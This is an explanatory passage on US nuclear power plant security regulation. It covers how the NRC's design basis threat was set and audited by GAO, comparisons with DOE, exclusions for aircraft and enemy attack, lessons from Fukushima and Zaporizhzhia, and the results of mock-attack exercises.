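The Commission also told the staff to keep assessing capabilities outside the profile and to bring any new recommendations to the regular threat reviews. It expected a period of "regulatory stability", without major changes to the rules, so that plants could adjust. Plants have to stop attackers from destroying or disabling vital equipment, and the Commission supported a clarification that they do not have to "defeat" an attack in the sense of taking the offensive, which the law does not allow private guards to do.

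### What GAO found and how the NRC replied

GAO called the process "generally logical and well defined" but criticised two points at which other considerations had entered it. The first was the consultation with industry. The threat analysts collected the industry's comments themselves while they were still analysing intelligence, which created the appearance that they based changes on "what industry considered reasonable and feasible to defend against". GAO did not claim to have proved that this was the real reason, but it noted that the staff had made changes the industry recommended although the intelligence had not changed.

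NRC officials answered that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of how reasonable the necessary defences would be. The first reason is possible, because analysts can reread the same reports and reach a different view. The second rather supports the criticism, because what a company can reasonably do about a weapon has no bearing on whether terrorists have it. Under the NRC's own division of labour, the commissioners were also supposed to judge what was reasonable.

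In a letter printed with GAO's report, the NRC's executive director for operations, Luis Reyes, said the agency had deliberately consulted outsiders while still drafting the new profile because it wanted one quickly after September 2001. He said it had since returned to its usual practice, in which the staff finish a proposal before anyone outside comments. The auditors thought this was not enough, because threat assessment is continuous and analysts who had heard the industry's views on one revision would already be at work on the next.

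The second point was the commissioners' decision. The auditors accepted that commissioners may consider what is reasonable for a private guard force, but the commissioners had no explicit criteria for deciding what was reasonable. According to GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2006), the testimony that accompanied the report, this made the process less transparent and potentially less rigorous. Nobody had settled whether the commissioners could consider cost, or whether a plant could leave a threat to the police because they were already dealing with it. The Commission had asked its lawyers for a paper on what makes an attack characteristic of an enemy of the United States, but they produced an analysis rather than a document for the Commission to approve.

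Reyes rejected "any implication of arbitrariness" and wrote that the votes and accompanying memoranda sufficiently explained the decisions. He feared that detailed criteria would restrict the commissioners' judgement. GAO replied that it wanted general criteria or definitions, not detailed prescriptions. For the two weapons, at least, the record supports GAO's position, because the votes contain several reasons and a reader could not tell which one the Commission had adopted.

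GAO recommended that a part of the NRC other than its threat branch collect outside comments, and that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria. It later marked both recommendations as implemented. In response to the first, the NRC arranged for another branch of the same office to evaluate comments first, and for the threat branch not to handle them until it had given senior management an initial assessment. This largely separates threat assessment from the handling of comments, though it still allows contact later. For the second, GAO relied on the 2007 rule. The NRC set no such criteria in that rule, but it did explain that the enemy exclusion was aimed at attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out, which addresses part of what GAO had asked for.

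### What "reasonable" means

The 2007 rule contains the nearest thing to a public criterion. In it, the NRC reasoned that a profile would be unreasonable if guards could meet it only with weapons they cannot legally have. This sets a fairly clear upper limit, but the limit could rise because Congress had just empowered the NRC to authorise more sophisticated weapons for plant guards. The agency acknowledged that better-equipped guards might one day make a larger profile reasonable.

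The criterion can explain why a private company need not shoot down aircraft, but below that limit it doesn't help much. It doesn't obviously explain why the two weapons were removed from the profile, since a plant can build a stronger wall without military weapons. One commissioner thought that plants could afford to defend against one of the two, and the Commission ordered a study of the costs and the changes needed.

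Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, challenged the test in a federal appeals court together with a Californian citizens' group and the state of New York. It argued in its brief that the NRC had never adequately explained how it decided what guards can reasonably face, and that the test unlawfully let cost limit the protection of the public. The court ruled for the agency in July 2009. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Public Citizen v. NRC*, it held that the NRC had reasonably confined its rule to threats a private force can be expected to meet, and had not acted arbitrarily in leaving out attacks from the air. Hall wrote the opinion (*Public Citizen v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2009), and one judge dissented in part. The central issue was air attack, the easiest threat to justify leaving out, so the ruling helps less in deciding whether to include a borderline weapon.

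### The objection that the order is backwards

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group in Washington, drew a harsher conclusion from the audit. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*, given at the congressional hearing on the audit, Brian said that the profile reflected "what industry is willing to pay for" instead of what the intelligence warranted. She thought the NRC had reasoned backward, and that security professionals should first establish the threat and then work out what it takes to meet it. If private guards could not do the job, she said, the government should step in at the industry's expense.

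Unlike GAO's auditors, Brian treated industry influence as established. She also attributed the smaller vehicle bomb to the commissioners, whereas in GAO's account the staff had reduced its size before the vote.

Her argument about the order of the steps would apply even if the NRC did everything honestly and openly. It would still publish one profile that combined an estimate of the threat with a limit on what companies must do, and a reader couldn't tell how much the limit had removed. Her scheme would separate the assessed threat from the company's share of it, so the remainder would be visible and someone would have to be responsible for it. The NRC already has secret threat assessments, but it has never accepted that someone must formally take responsibility for the remainder. In 2007 it called a fixed boundary between the plants' duties and the government's neither possible nor desirable.

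### The Department of Energy's different answer

The Department of Energy (DOE), which owns the American nuclear weapons sites, has its own design basis threats. GAO's *Nuclear Security* reports that the department took almost two years to replace the profile that the attacks of September 2001 had made obsolete. It issued the new one in May 2003, a month after the NRC's, and revised it in October 2004 and November 2005. It gave its sites until October 2006 to comply fully with the sabotage profile.

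NRC staff had a long-standing commitment to keep protection comparable at comparable facilities. The NRC and DOE exchanged information throughout and used much the same evidence. Both based the number of attackers on the size of terrorist cells, and both showed GAO similar analyses of past vehicle bombs. But DOE's profile for sabotage included weapons and other capabilities that the NRC's did not, although NRC staff had included some of these in their drafts. GAO concluded that the NRC's requirements were generally less rigorous, and that adding DOE's weapons would have forced power plants to take substantial further measures.

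DOE required protection against a still larger force at sites holding nuclear weapons or material for them. Brian told the hearing that this force was three times the size of the NRC's. That ratio is unconfirmed, and she seems to have been comparing reactors with weapons sites. NRC officials consider that comparison invalid, because theft could do more harm than sabotage and thieves have to escape. Brian replied that the attackers to fear at a weapons site are also suicidal and would set off an improvised device on the spot, so they would not need to escape.

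Both DOE sites and commercial fuel plants licensed by the NRC hold weapons-grade material, but GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007) found that the two agencies set different requirements for protecting it. The auditors wanted a common profile. World Nuclear News' *GAO calls for standardized security at US nuclear sites* reported that the NRC and the part of DOE that runs the weapons programme disagreed, and that the NRC's spokeswoman argued the facilities were of different types. POGO's *GAO Report* quotes the auditors as finding that the NRC believed the "Postulated Threat", the intelligence community's estimate of attackers against such material, did not apply to commercial facilities.

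The same material is equally useful to a bomb-maker whichever agency oversees it, so consequences alone can't explain the gap between the DOE and NRC profiles. The agencies must differ in how they apply the intelligence to their sites or in what they think they may demand. DOE sets the profile for sites it owns and pays for the security itself, while the NRC sets one for companies that can lobby against the cost. Brian considered that lobbying decisive, noting that DOE's guards are private too. The comparison fits her view, but it also fits a less damning one, that the NRC was more sceptical about attackers bringing certain weapons to a commercial site. It shows that similar intelligence left room for at least two profiles, but not which one was right.

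DOE also changed its policy. Lobsenz reported in the trade press that the later policy set protection by site, and his sources attributed this partly to new intelligence analyses of the threat to particular sites. POGO objected that sites guarding the same material should meet the same requirements, and it later supported a single profile for all American nuclear facilities, public or private, that pose catastrophic risks.

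### A thought experiment: the September plot in August 2001

Suppose that in August 2001 an NRC analyst receives a report that nineteen men plan to hijack four airliners and fly them into buildings, one of them a nuclear plant. The analyst screens each feature of the plot using the process GAO describes. Nothing suggests that the NRC had such a report.

The profile already covered much of the September 11 plot. The NRC says that since 1979 it had assumed attackers would be willing to die. The text included hand-held weapons, and a team of four or five fits its phrase "several persons". Only the use of an airliner as a weapon was new. An airliner is civilian equipment, so it probably would not be excluded as a military capability, though an analyst might class any attack from the air as military.

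For an analyst working before September 2001, two of the later factors favour including al Qaeda's plot to crash a hijacked airliner. The group operates across borders and bombed two American embassies in 1998, and airliners are everywhere. But frequency excludes the plot, because nobody has carried out such an attack. The nearest precedent is from December 1994, when Algerian militants hijacked an Air France jet, perhaps intending to crash it in Paris. French police stormed it on the ground at Marseille. Without past attacks, the analyst also has no evidence for the factors of location and type of target.

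In 2007 the NRC said its staff consider tactics that potential attackers have discussed or trained for, as well as those they have used. A credible report of a plot would count as discussion. An analyst who applied that standard might have passed an airliner attack on to the commissioners, who would then have asked whether a private guard force could reasonably be expected to stop it. In April 2003, when the frequency of such attacks was no longer an obstacle, the Commission said that defence against an airborne attack was primarily the federal government's responsibility and left it out of the design basis threat.

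## Attacks above the profile: who is responsible and what plants must still do

When the commissioners left airborne attack out of the design basis threat in April 2003, power reactor licensees had already been under orders for fourteen months to prepare for the damage an aircraft could do. The guards did not have to stop an airliner, but the plant's engineers had to work out how to keep the fuel cool after one hit. An attack can therefore be "beyond the design basis", meaning that the facility does not have to defeat it, and still require substantial preparation from the licensee.

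### Three meanings of "beyond the design basis"

The phrase covers threats in quite different positions, so it helps to give each position a name.

- An unconsidered threat is one that nobody has a duty to think about.
- An assigned threat is one that the government takes on in place of the operator. The armed forces, the police or the aviation authorities are supposed to stop it.
- A mitigated threat is one that the operator need not defeat, but whose damage it must be able to limit.

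A threat can be both assigned and mitigated. For the reactors already running in 2003, a hijacked airliner was both.

In its 2007 rule, the NRC instead called any attacking force outside the profile "beyond-DBT", regardless of why it fell outside. The agency expected that guards facing such a force would keep fighting, with "a graded reduction in effectiveness", and that the licensee and the state and federal authorities would use whatever resources they needed. It did not say how steep the reduction could be.

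The NRC also acknowledged that it cannot demand military forces to protect a plant, so when it assigns a threat to the government, it relies on agencies it does not control. It works with them through joint planning, exercises and site reviews. The Department of Homeland Security led the reviews, in which federal agencies and the industry assessed how exposed a plant was to attack, what an attack would do, and how well the plant, the police and the emergency services could respond together. Two commenters objected that in some big cities outside help could not arrive in time. The NRC disagreed, but treated the point as outside the scope of the rule.

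Responsibility for capabilities just above the profile is harder to assign. The staff had studied the two weapons that the commissioners struck out in 2003 and thought their use plausible, but nobody has publicly made a particular agency responsible for them. Something similar seems to have happened in January 2009, when the staff proposed adding further capabilities to the secret part of the profile. According to news reports that the Congressional Research Service cites, the proposal failed on a 2–2 vote with one seat vacant.

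### The rule about enemies of the United States

In 1967, twelve years before the NRC put its design basis threats into section 73.1, its predecessor issued section 50.13 of title 10. Under this rule, a licensee need not provide design features or other measures specifically to protect against attacks, including sabotage, by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". The exemption also covers the effects of weapons that the United States uses or deploys for its defence.

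The rule developed alongside a dispute in Florida, which the D.C. Circuit recounted in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968). Early in 1966, Florida Power & Light applied to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident who argued his own case, asked to take part in the licensing hearing because he feared a bombing attack from Cuba. He said the likelihood of an attack should be judged for 1970 to 2011, when he expected the reactors to be running, rather than for 1967.

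The hearing board let Siegel take part, and on 14 February 1967 it asked the Atomic Energy Commission whether it should consider enemy attack at all. Six days later the Commission sent the board a copy of a proposed rule, approved on 9 February, and told it not to consider the subject. When Siegel tried to ask witnesses about enemy attack, the board stopped him. The Commission adopted the rule that September, describing it as a statement of what it had always done.

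The Commission defended the policy by arguing that a civilian company could not accurately foresee how an enemy would attack, let alone design against it. The country had always relied on its military for defense against such attacks, it said, and every citizen shared the burden. Much of the relevant information was secret, and the Commission thought it unwise to discuss the rest in public hearings. It added that the massive containment structures and rapid shutdown systems might help in an attack, although they were not designed for that purpose.

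The D.C. Circuit upheld both the construction permits and the rule in August 1968. It found that Congress had given the Commission unusually wide discretion, and saw no sign that Congress had meant "the common defense and security" or "the public health and safety" to include enemy attack. An applicant had to prove that its plant was secure against the applicant's own "treachery, negligence, or incapacity". The court thought nobody would build a plant if applicants also had to prove it safe from every weapon a foreign enemy might own during the plant's life.

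The 1967 rule left the job of stopping an enemy attack to the government, but the licensing process did not consider the threat. The board could not examine it, and the company had no duty to prepare for the damage. Siegel's point about the plant's lifetime also got no real answer, and the court thought the Commission did not have to give one.

The NRC now has much less freedom to ignore sabotage. In *Public Citizen v. NRC*, the 2009 case about aircraft, the Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that the "extremely broad discretion" recognised in *Siegel* "would not apply today". The court explained, in the text carried by Environmental Law Reporter, that the NRC has since set its own design basis threats as part of adequate protection and that Congress has ordered it to consider a list of threats.

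### How the NRC used the enemy rule, and how it did not

The NRC never read section 50.13 as excusing plants from defending against al Qaeda, although a literal reading could support that, since the group is an enemy of the United States and could count as an "other person". GAO found that in 2003 the agency did not use the rule to exempt plants from defending against terrorist groups. It relied instead on what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to do.

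The rule still had influence in 2003, because the industry and one commissioner relied on it when they objected to particular weapons.

The industry had tried a broader version of this argument in 1994, when it claimed that section 50.13 exempted plants from the new vehicle barriers. The NRC answered that building a vehicle barrier is much more practical than defending against a missile, and that the rule exempts plants only from providing protection that is the job of the national defence establishment. In 2007 industry commenters argued that any enlargement of the profile would conflict with section 50.13. The NRC rejected this too, saying that the profile describes attacks and capabilities, regardless of who the attackers are or who sponsors them.

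The NRC's reading makes practical sense, because a guard who sees armed people at the fence cannot check who sent them. But it leaves the words "or other person" with little obvious effect. If a foreign government sent a small team with ordinary weapons, the plant would presumably have to stop it, even though the attackers would be enemies in the ordinary sense.

### Why the NRC left aircraft out

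The idea of flying an airliner into a nuclear site was not new in 2001. According to Deinken's *Malevolent Acts and Nuclear Power*, three hijackers in November 1972 made a pilot circle the atomic complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and threatened to crash into it unless they got what they wanted. The plant suspended operations. The Atomic Energy Commission insisted that no crash could have set off a nuclear explosion there and any escape of radiation would have been minor.

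When Congress told the NRC to consider threats from the air, the agency adopted what it called a two-track approach. Other parts of the government would stop the aircraft, and licensees would limit the damage if one got through. In the terms used above, the NRC treated the airliner as both an assigned and a mitigated threat.

The NRC argued that the federal government should handle this threat because stopping an aircraft in flight takes military equipment such as ground-based missiles, and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Transportation and Justice should decide where to put them. A power company that had such missiles would still need time to confirm that an aircraft was hostile and get permission to fire, and firing might harm the surrounding community. The agency also listed steps others had taken since September 2001, including reinforced cockpit doors, more air marshals,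 better passenger screening and advice to pilots not to loiter near power plants.

To estimate the damage a large commercial aircraft could do, the NRC relied on engineering studies of a limited number of plants. It said the studies confirmed a low likelihood that such an aircraft would both damage the core and release enough radioactivity to affect the public. It also said that if there were a release, staff would still have time to take the measures the NRC had ordered. The agency has not published the studies.

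### The petition for steel shields

In 2004 the Committee to Bridge the Gap petitioned the NRC for steel shields, a defense that did not require missiles. The petition, PRM-73-12, also asked the agency to revise security plans, inspections and mock attacks to fit a larger profile. The attorneys general of seven states wrote in support.

The NRC granted part of the petition in its 2005 proposal because its draft already included several of the requested changes, such as attackers' willingness to die. The size of the attacking force is secret, so the petitioners could not tell how close the NRC's profile was to the one they wanted. In March 2007 the NRC denied the requests on airborne attack and the shields.

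In its second denial, the NRC rejected the shields on the grounds that the mitigation measures already gave the public adequate protection. The argument about military weapons does not explain this decision, because a power company can put up steel beams even though it may not own anti-aircraft missiles. The decision depended instead on how well the mitigation measures would work, and the evidence for that was mostly secret.

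### Public Citizen v. NRC

Before the 2007 rule, Public Citizen and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace sued the NRC for revising the profile without proper rulemaking. That case became moot when the agency agreed to write a rule. Both groups sued again over the 2007 rule because it did not require plants to defend against an attack like those of September 2001, and New York State filed its own petition.

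A Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one for the NRC on the question of aircraft. It applied a lenient standard, under which a court overturns an agency's decision only for failures such as ignoring an important part of the problem or giving an explanation that contradicts the agency's evidence. The judges therefore upheld the NRC's decision as defensible without finding that a plant would survive a crash.

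Judge Hall reasoned that attackers use a land vehicle to get into a site, where guards can fight them, whereas an aircraft is itself the explosive weapon, more like a missile, and leaves no crew alive to fight. Only anti-aircraft weapons could actively stop it, so the thinking behind section 50.13 applied and defence was the government's responsibility. Once the NRC had excluded aircraft from the profile for this reason, it had no duty to consider shields in the same rule.

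The comparison is less convincing for a vehicle bomb, which is also a weapon and may also kill its driver. Guards can stop a truck at a checkpoint, but plants mainly keep truck bombs at a distance with passive barriers, the kind of defense the petitioners wanted against aircraft. Hall answered that the NRC had required the 1994 barriers as a "matter of prudence", beyond what adequate protection demanded, so they set no precedent for what it requires. She added in a footnote that aircraft are fewer than trucks or boats and that federal agencies watch the airspace far more closely than they could watch every road and waterway.

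The petitioners also argued that the NRC had abandoned its duty to protect the public. The court disagreed, quoting another appeals court, which wrote in 2004 that relying on other agencies "is not equivalent to ignoring the risk". It noted that the NRC was also helping to coordinate those agencies. Federal efforts would prevent most attacks, and the court found it "not implausible" that mitigation measures would prevent serious harm from the rest.

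The court saw no evidence that cost had driven the NRC's decision. But it pointed out that the NRC could lawfully have considered the cost of shields, because protection was already adequate without them and the agency may consider cost for measures that go beyond adequate protection.

Judge Thomas agreed that it was acceptable to divide the work between companies and the government according to what guards can reasonably do. He dissented because he did not believe the NRC had justified its confidence about the damage a large jet would cause. The studies in the public record, some of which the agency had commissioned, warned that some plants might not withstand the impact. The NRC had cited its own unpublished studies for the opposite conclusion, without mentioning the earlier ones or showing its studies to the judges, even in redacted form.

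His objection is strong. If the mitigation measures work as the NRC claims, it makes sense to leave the aircraft itself to the air force. If they don't, the public depends entirely on no attacker getting through. Some of the older studies dated from the 1970s and 1980s, and the NRC had better computer models by 2007. The older studies may therefore have been too pessimistic, but the agency did not say so in the rule.

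### Intruders who arrive by air

An aircraft can also carry attackers to a site. Hall's reasons do not cover this case, because guards can use the weapons they already have to fight attackers who land alive. The NRC's argument about missiles does not settle it either.

The public profile mentions only land and water vehicles as transport. The reason on record for leaving out entry by air dates from 2003, when the staff said past attacks had shown no significant use of the tactic against fixed sites. New evidence could change that judgement, whereas the reason for leaving out the airliner as a weapon would still apply even if such attacks became common. Jaczko made this distinction in his vote on the 2007 rule, and small drones have since made it more pressing.

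### Limiting the damage

The duty to limit damage comes from section B.5.b of the order of 25 February 2002. Licensees had to assume that a fire or explosion had destroyed a large area of the plant, and plan how to maintain or restore cooling for the reactor core, the containment building and the pool of used fuel. The plans could use resources that licensees already had or could readily get.

The task is more manageable than it may sound, as a rough calculation shows. Take a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power. A few hours after shutdown its fuel gives off about one per cent of that, or 30 megawatts. Heating a kilogram of cold water to boiling point and turning it into steam takes about 2.6 megajoules, so

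30 megajoules per second ÷ 2.6 megajoules per kilogram ≈ 12 kilograms per second.

A portable pump can deliver twelve litres of water a second. It is harder to get the pump, hoses, fuel and trained people to the right place in time while part of the plant is burning and there may be no lights or working instruments.

Inspections in 2002 and 2003, along with further studies, showed large differences in how well plants initially did this. The NRC then drew up a list of best practices, asked each plant to consider the ones that applied to it by the end of August 2005, and inspected every plant again that year. It ordered additional measures in June 2006.

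The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009) added these duties to the regulations. The agency first planned to put them in the security rules in part 73. Commenters objected that they had little to do with a plant's security organisation, and the NRC moved them to part 50, which governs reactor licences. They became section 50.54(hh)(2), which required strategies for fighting fires, limiting damage to fuel and minimising any release. A companion paragraph covered what staff should do when warned that an aircraft may be about to attack.

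In 2019 the NRC moved the fire and explosion strategies again, to section 50.155, which also contains requirements for natural disasters. The placement makes sense because a licensee has to plan for the loss of a large area of the plant without having to identify an attacker or decide whether the cause was an attack.

### New reactors and aircraft

The NRC set a higher standard for reactors not yet built. Its October 2007 proposal would have covered only designs it had not already certified. A year later, its staff recommended extending the rule to all new reactors, and the commissioners agreed, three to one, in February 2009. Westinghouse had anticipated the issue in May 2007, when it proposed adding steel plates to the concrete building that shields its AP1000 reactor.

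Under the final rule, published that June, an applicant must assess what the impact of a large commercial aircraft would do to its particular design. It must then include features which ensure that

- the core stays cooled or the containment stays intact, and
- the used fuel stays cooled or its pool stays whole.

The applicant has to show this "with reduced use of operator actions", according to the text the Congressional Research Service quotes. At an existing plant, people have to bring pumps after the crash, but a new plant should depend on them less because more of its protection is in the building.

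The NRC insisted that none of this put aircraft into the design basis threat. In its announcement, it described the rule as providing a margin of safety well beyond what adequate protection required, and repeated that preventing such an impact was the federal government's job. For new reactors, as for old ones, the government is therefore responsible for preventing an aircraft attack and the plant for mitigating it, but the mitigation at new reactors must be stronger. Critics wanted the NRC to apply the rule to existing reactors as well, but it declined, again because it considered the 2002 measures sufficient.

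### What Fukushima showed

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the electricity grid. The tsunami that followed flooded most of its backup generators and much of its battery power. Three reactors had been running, and all three cores melted. Workers improvised, using fire engines to pump in water and car batteries to power instruments, but the water came too late to save the fuel.

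After the 2011 tsunami, the Fukushima Daiichi plant needed much the same things as a plant hit by an airliner. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the accident might have been preventable if the Japanese regulator had passed on the American measures of 2002 and the plant's owner had adopted them. American officials had written those measures with terrorists in mind, but they would also have been useful against the tsunami. This is probably the best evidence for planning around the loss of a function, such as cooling, as well as around particular causes.

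The NRC drew the same conclusion. In March 2012 it ordered every plant to prepare for a long loss of electrical power and of its normal source of cooling water, using portable equipment on site and further supplies from elsewhere. The industry set up two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, to send equipment to any plant within a day.

The lesson has limits, because equipment meant for any kind of emergency must also survive the emergency. When NRC inspectors checked American plants in the spring of 2011, they found some of the 2002 equipment in places where an earthquake or flood could have disabled it. Licensees had stored it with fires and explosions in mind. The staff's draft of section 50.155 would have made plants protect the equipment against floods and earthquakes as re-estimated after Fukushima. In January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to remove that provision, so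 the rule requires reasonable protection against the hazards each plant was originally designed for.

Attackers, unlike a tsunami, can also stay on the site and damage replacement equipment. At Fukushima, the hydrogen explosion at one reactor accidentally wrecked hoses and cables that workers had just laid for another. Attackers could do such damage on purpose, or shoot at the people carrying the hoses. Mitigation measures are therefore much more useful against an attack that is over in a moment, like an aircraft crash, than against attackers who are still on the site.

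### Zaporizhzhia

In the early hours of 4 March 2022, Russian troops with armoured vehicles seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southern Ukraine, the largest in Europe. The fighting set fire to a training building but caused no release of radiation. Ukrainian staff kept running the six reactors under Russian control.

No company could meet a profile that included this force. In the United States, section 50.13 would excuse a licensee from trying, and its original reasoning holds up well here because defending the plant was part of defending the country. Ukraine had also assigned the threat of seizure by an army to its armed forces, which could not stop it. A more demanding profile for the plant's guards would probably have changed only the number of people killed.

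International law on nuclear security barely covered such a case. The amended Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material does not govern the activities of armed forces during an armed conflict. The laws of war restrict attacks on nuclear power stations, with exceptions, but they are addressed to armies and give plant operators no basis for planning. The people who write security requirements had barely considered long military occupation as a threat.

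The sabotage profile assumes that attackers want to cause a radioactive release. The occupiers of Zaporizhzhia had reason to avoid one, because they wanted to keep the plant and had their own soldiers living in it. That may have protected the fuel as much as any equipment did, so the case is weak evidence about how a plant would fare against an army that wanted to destroy it.

Ordinary safety measures also helped. By September 2022 operators had shut down all six reactors, and the fuel has needed less cooling as it has aged. The destruction of the Kakhovka dam in June 2023 drained the reservoir that had supplied the plant's water, but staff could still cool the fuel with an on-site pond and newly drilled wells. Diesel generators supplied power each time the fighting cut the plant off from the grid.

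Mitigation measures normally assume that staff are free to act and that help can reach them, but neither is certain in an occupied plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency has kept inspectors at Ukraine's occupied Zaporizhzhya plant since September 2022. They can observe and mediate but cannot command either army. In September 2025 the plant lost all outside power for the tenth time in the war and ran on diesel generators for about a month. Crews could repair the power lines only after the agency persuaded both sides to stop firing near them.

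## Mock attacks: what testing against a fixed attacker shows

The NRC expects a power company's guards to stop the attackers described in the design basis threat, but not an army like the one that took Zaporizhzhia. At least once every three years, it tests the guards in a force-on-force exercise, in which a trained team carries out a mock attack on the plant.

### How an exercise runs

When GAO studied the programme in 2005, an inspection took 350 hours on site and typically included three mock attacks over three days. The NRC cut the number of mock attacks it leads in each inspection to two in about 2014, and to one at the start of 2026.

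NRC staff described the current sequence in a background paper for the commissioners. In the first week on site, inspectors tour the plant, study the licensee's plan for defending it and play out attacks on a model. They choose target sets and write scenarios to probe possible weaknesses, with advice from serving members of US Special Operations Command. The mock attackers turn each scenario into a detailed mission, which the inspectors must approve. The attackers then have two weeks (three from 2027) to rehearse. During that time, the licensee plans how to control the exercise and may challenge any part of a scenario that it considers unrealistic or outside the design basis threat.

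The mock attack takes place in the second week on site. A second group of guards plays the defenders while the normal shift keeps protecting the plant. Both sides fire blanks from weapons fitted with laser equipment that registers hits, and referees called controllers follow the participants. The NRC limits the attackers to the number of people, amount of explosives, weapons and tactics in the profile. The attackers try to reach a chosen target set and simulate destroying everything in it. The police take no part, although the guards simulate calling them.

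The NRC then grades the result. The definitions and counts below come mostly from its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for calendar year 2025.

| Result | Meaning | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carried out their approved strategy and protected the target set | 30 |
| Marginal | The attackers simulated destroying part of the target set before the guards stopped them | 1 |
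| Indeterminate | An anomaly, such as a serious refereeing failure, left the outcome unclear | 0 |
| Ineffective | The attackers simulated destroying the whole target set | 2 |

An exercise is ineffective when the mock attackers achieve their full objective. At a reactor, this leads to a Green finding, the lowest of four grades, which the NRC uses for matters of very low security significance. That is a mild grade for such a failure. The licensee has to correct the problem and provide temporary protection in the meantime where necessary, after which the NRC takes no further action.

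### The first programme and its failure rate

The NRC has run mock attacks since 1991, according to a Turkish news report, Habertürk's *ABD’de nükleer santrallerde komando tarzı güvenlik tatbikatları kaldırılıyor*. In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001*, Lyman (2026) writes that by 1998 the first programme, the Operational Safeguards Response Evaluation, had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and that at 27 of them (47 per cent) the guards could not stop the attackers from simulating enough damage to cause a meltdown. Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists and has argued with the NRC about security for more than twenty years.

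Lyman adds that the plants had strengthened their security before the tests. He says the embarrassed industry then pressed the NRC to close the programme instead of fixing its problems. By his account, the NRC closed it in the summer of 1998 over the objections of David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the tests. The closure can't have lasted, because NRC staff write that the agency suspended its mock attacks after September 2001 while it reviewed security.

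This account of the motives comes from a critic. Lyman's failure rate counts plants, and a plant that lost one exercise out of several presumably counts as a failure, which makes the figure look worse than a rate per exercise would. Other features of the old tests probably made it look better. Under the regulation of the time, the attackers were only "several persons". In 2003 GAO urged the NRC to use attackers trained in terrorist tactics, to draw on the full capabilities in the profile, and to record hits with lasers instead of relying on the participants' judgement, presumably because the exercises lacked these features. The NRC was also visiting each plant only once every eight years.

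The NRC relaunched the programme in November 2004, once plants had implemented their new security plans. It adopted lasers, a three-year cycle and attackers with military training. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 made the three-year cycle a legal requirement. The Act also requires the exercises to simulate the design basis threat "to the maximum extent practicable", and requires the NRC to mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the results.

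### Results since then

Plants now fail far less often. The Congressional Research Service reports that the NRC carried out 23 inspections in 2012, and that in one exercise the attackers simulated destroying or damaging a complete target set. In 2025 the NRC did 18 inspections, 17 at power plants and one at a Category I fuel plant. Each should have had two exercises, but bad weather cancelled two and a lapse in government funding cancelled a third, leaving 33 in total.

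The two ineffective exercises in 2025 were 6 per cent of that year's total. From 2018 to 2025 the yearly number of ineffective exercises was 1, 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 and 2, with no visible trend. The NRC also held 18 of these inspections in 2023, according to Nuclear News' *NRC publishes report to Congress on security findings* (2024), which suggests that 2025 was an ordinary year. If every year had about 33 exercises, the eight failures from 2018 to 2025 would be roughly 3 per cent of the total.

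Counting inspections gives a fairer comparison with the 1990s. At most two of the 18 inspections in 2025 (11 per cent) contained a failure, compared with 47 per cent of plants in the first programme. The NRC enlarged the attacking force in between, so plants have very probably improved. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity, because 2025 closed the seventh three-year cycle and guards at a typical plant have now faced the same kind of exercise many times.

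The NRC doesn't publish which plants failed or how, so outsiders cannot tell whether the same sites keep losing.

### What GAO saw in three inspections

GAO's auditors attended three inspections at two sites. The first site looked impressive, with bullet-resistant posts, cameras, and large concrete blocks and boulders to stop vehicles, but its ability to defend against the profile was "at best questionable". At least some attackers got into the protected area in all three exercises, and in two they reached their targets. Nobody could be sure whether the guards had "killed" those attackers first. The laser equipment had problems, and some of the controllers were volunteers from the plant's staff with no security background.

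The NRC concluded that it could not validate the site's strategy in those two exercises. Its inspectors stayed until the licensee had installed extra equipment, then returned later for a second inspection. The licensee said it had spent $37 million on security in the six months between the two inspections. It raised guard posts from ground level, knocked down several buildings and put more officers inside the vital area. At the second inspection, the NRC judged the defence adequate. The lasers also worked better this time, and they showed that several officers had been firing at attackers too far away to hit. Inspectors probably could not have found that by reading a security plan.

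The auditors questioned how much the guards knew beforehand. During a safety walk before one exercise, an employee made gestures that may have revealed that evening's targets to officers. At another inspection, officers could watch the attackers take up positions inside the protected area before the exercise began. Many people attended each exercise and knew the scenario. The timing was also predictable. All three inspections had the same pattern of day and night attacks, and the attackers usually moved soon after the agreed window opened. Plants knew the date 8 to 12 weeks ahead.

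GAO did not establish that any guard used this information, but it said the lapses raised questions about whether the exercises were a true test. NRC officials replied that they had told inspectors to watch for signs of advance knowledge and had revised the procedure for safety walks.

Another problem is that the exercise ends as soon as the guards stop the attack. If they stop it at the outer fence, the exercise doesn't test the defenders inside the buildings. Even NEI, the industry's trade association, told GAO that exercises would be more valuable if the attackers could go on to challenge each layer of defense in turn. NRC officials thought the idea worth considering.

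In November 2005, GAO was cautious about vouching for every site. The NRC was then about a third of the way through its first cycle of new inspections, which it planned to finish by 2007.

### What a win supports

If the guards win a mock attack, the result supports the claim that this force, knowing the date weeks in advance, stopped an attacker of this size using these methods.

Even about that attacker, one win says less than it seems to. Take an imaginary plant whose guards would beat the profile's attackers seven times in ten, and assume that each exercise is independent of the others. The chance that this plant wins every exercise in an inspection is

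- 0.7 with one exercise,
- 0.7² = 0.49 with two,
- 0.7³ ≈ 0.34 with three.

An inspection with three exercises would catch this rather weak plant about two times in three, while an inspection with one exercise would catch it three times in ten. The NRC has cut the number of exercises per inspection from three to two and then to one, and each reduction makes a clean result more likely.

Guards who beat a given force in an exercise would presumably beat a smaller one that used the same methods, but the result doesn't show that they would beat a larger force, or one that did something the exercise left out. GAO wrote that because plants had designed their security around the profile, their capability was "essentially limited to how similar such an attack would be to the DBT".

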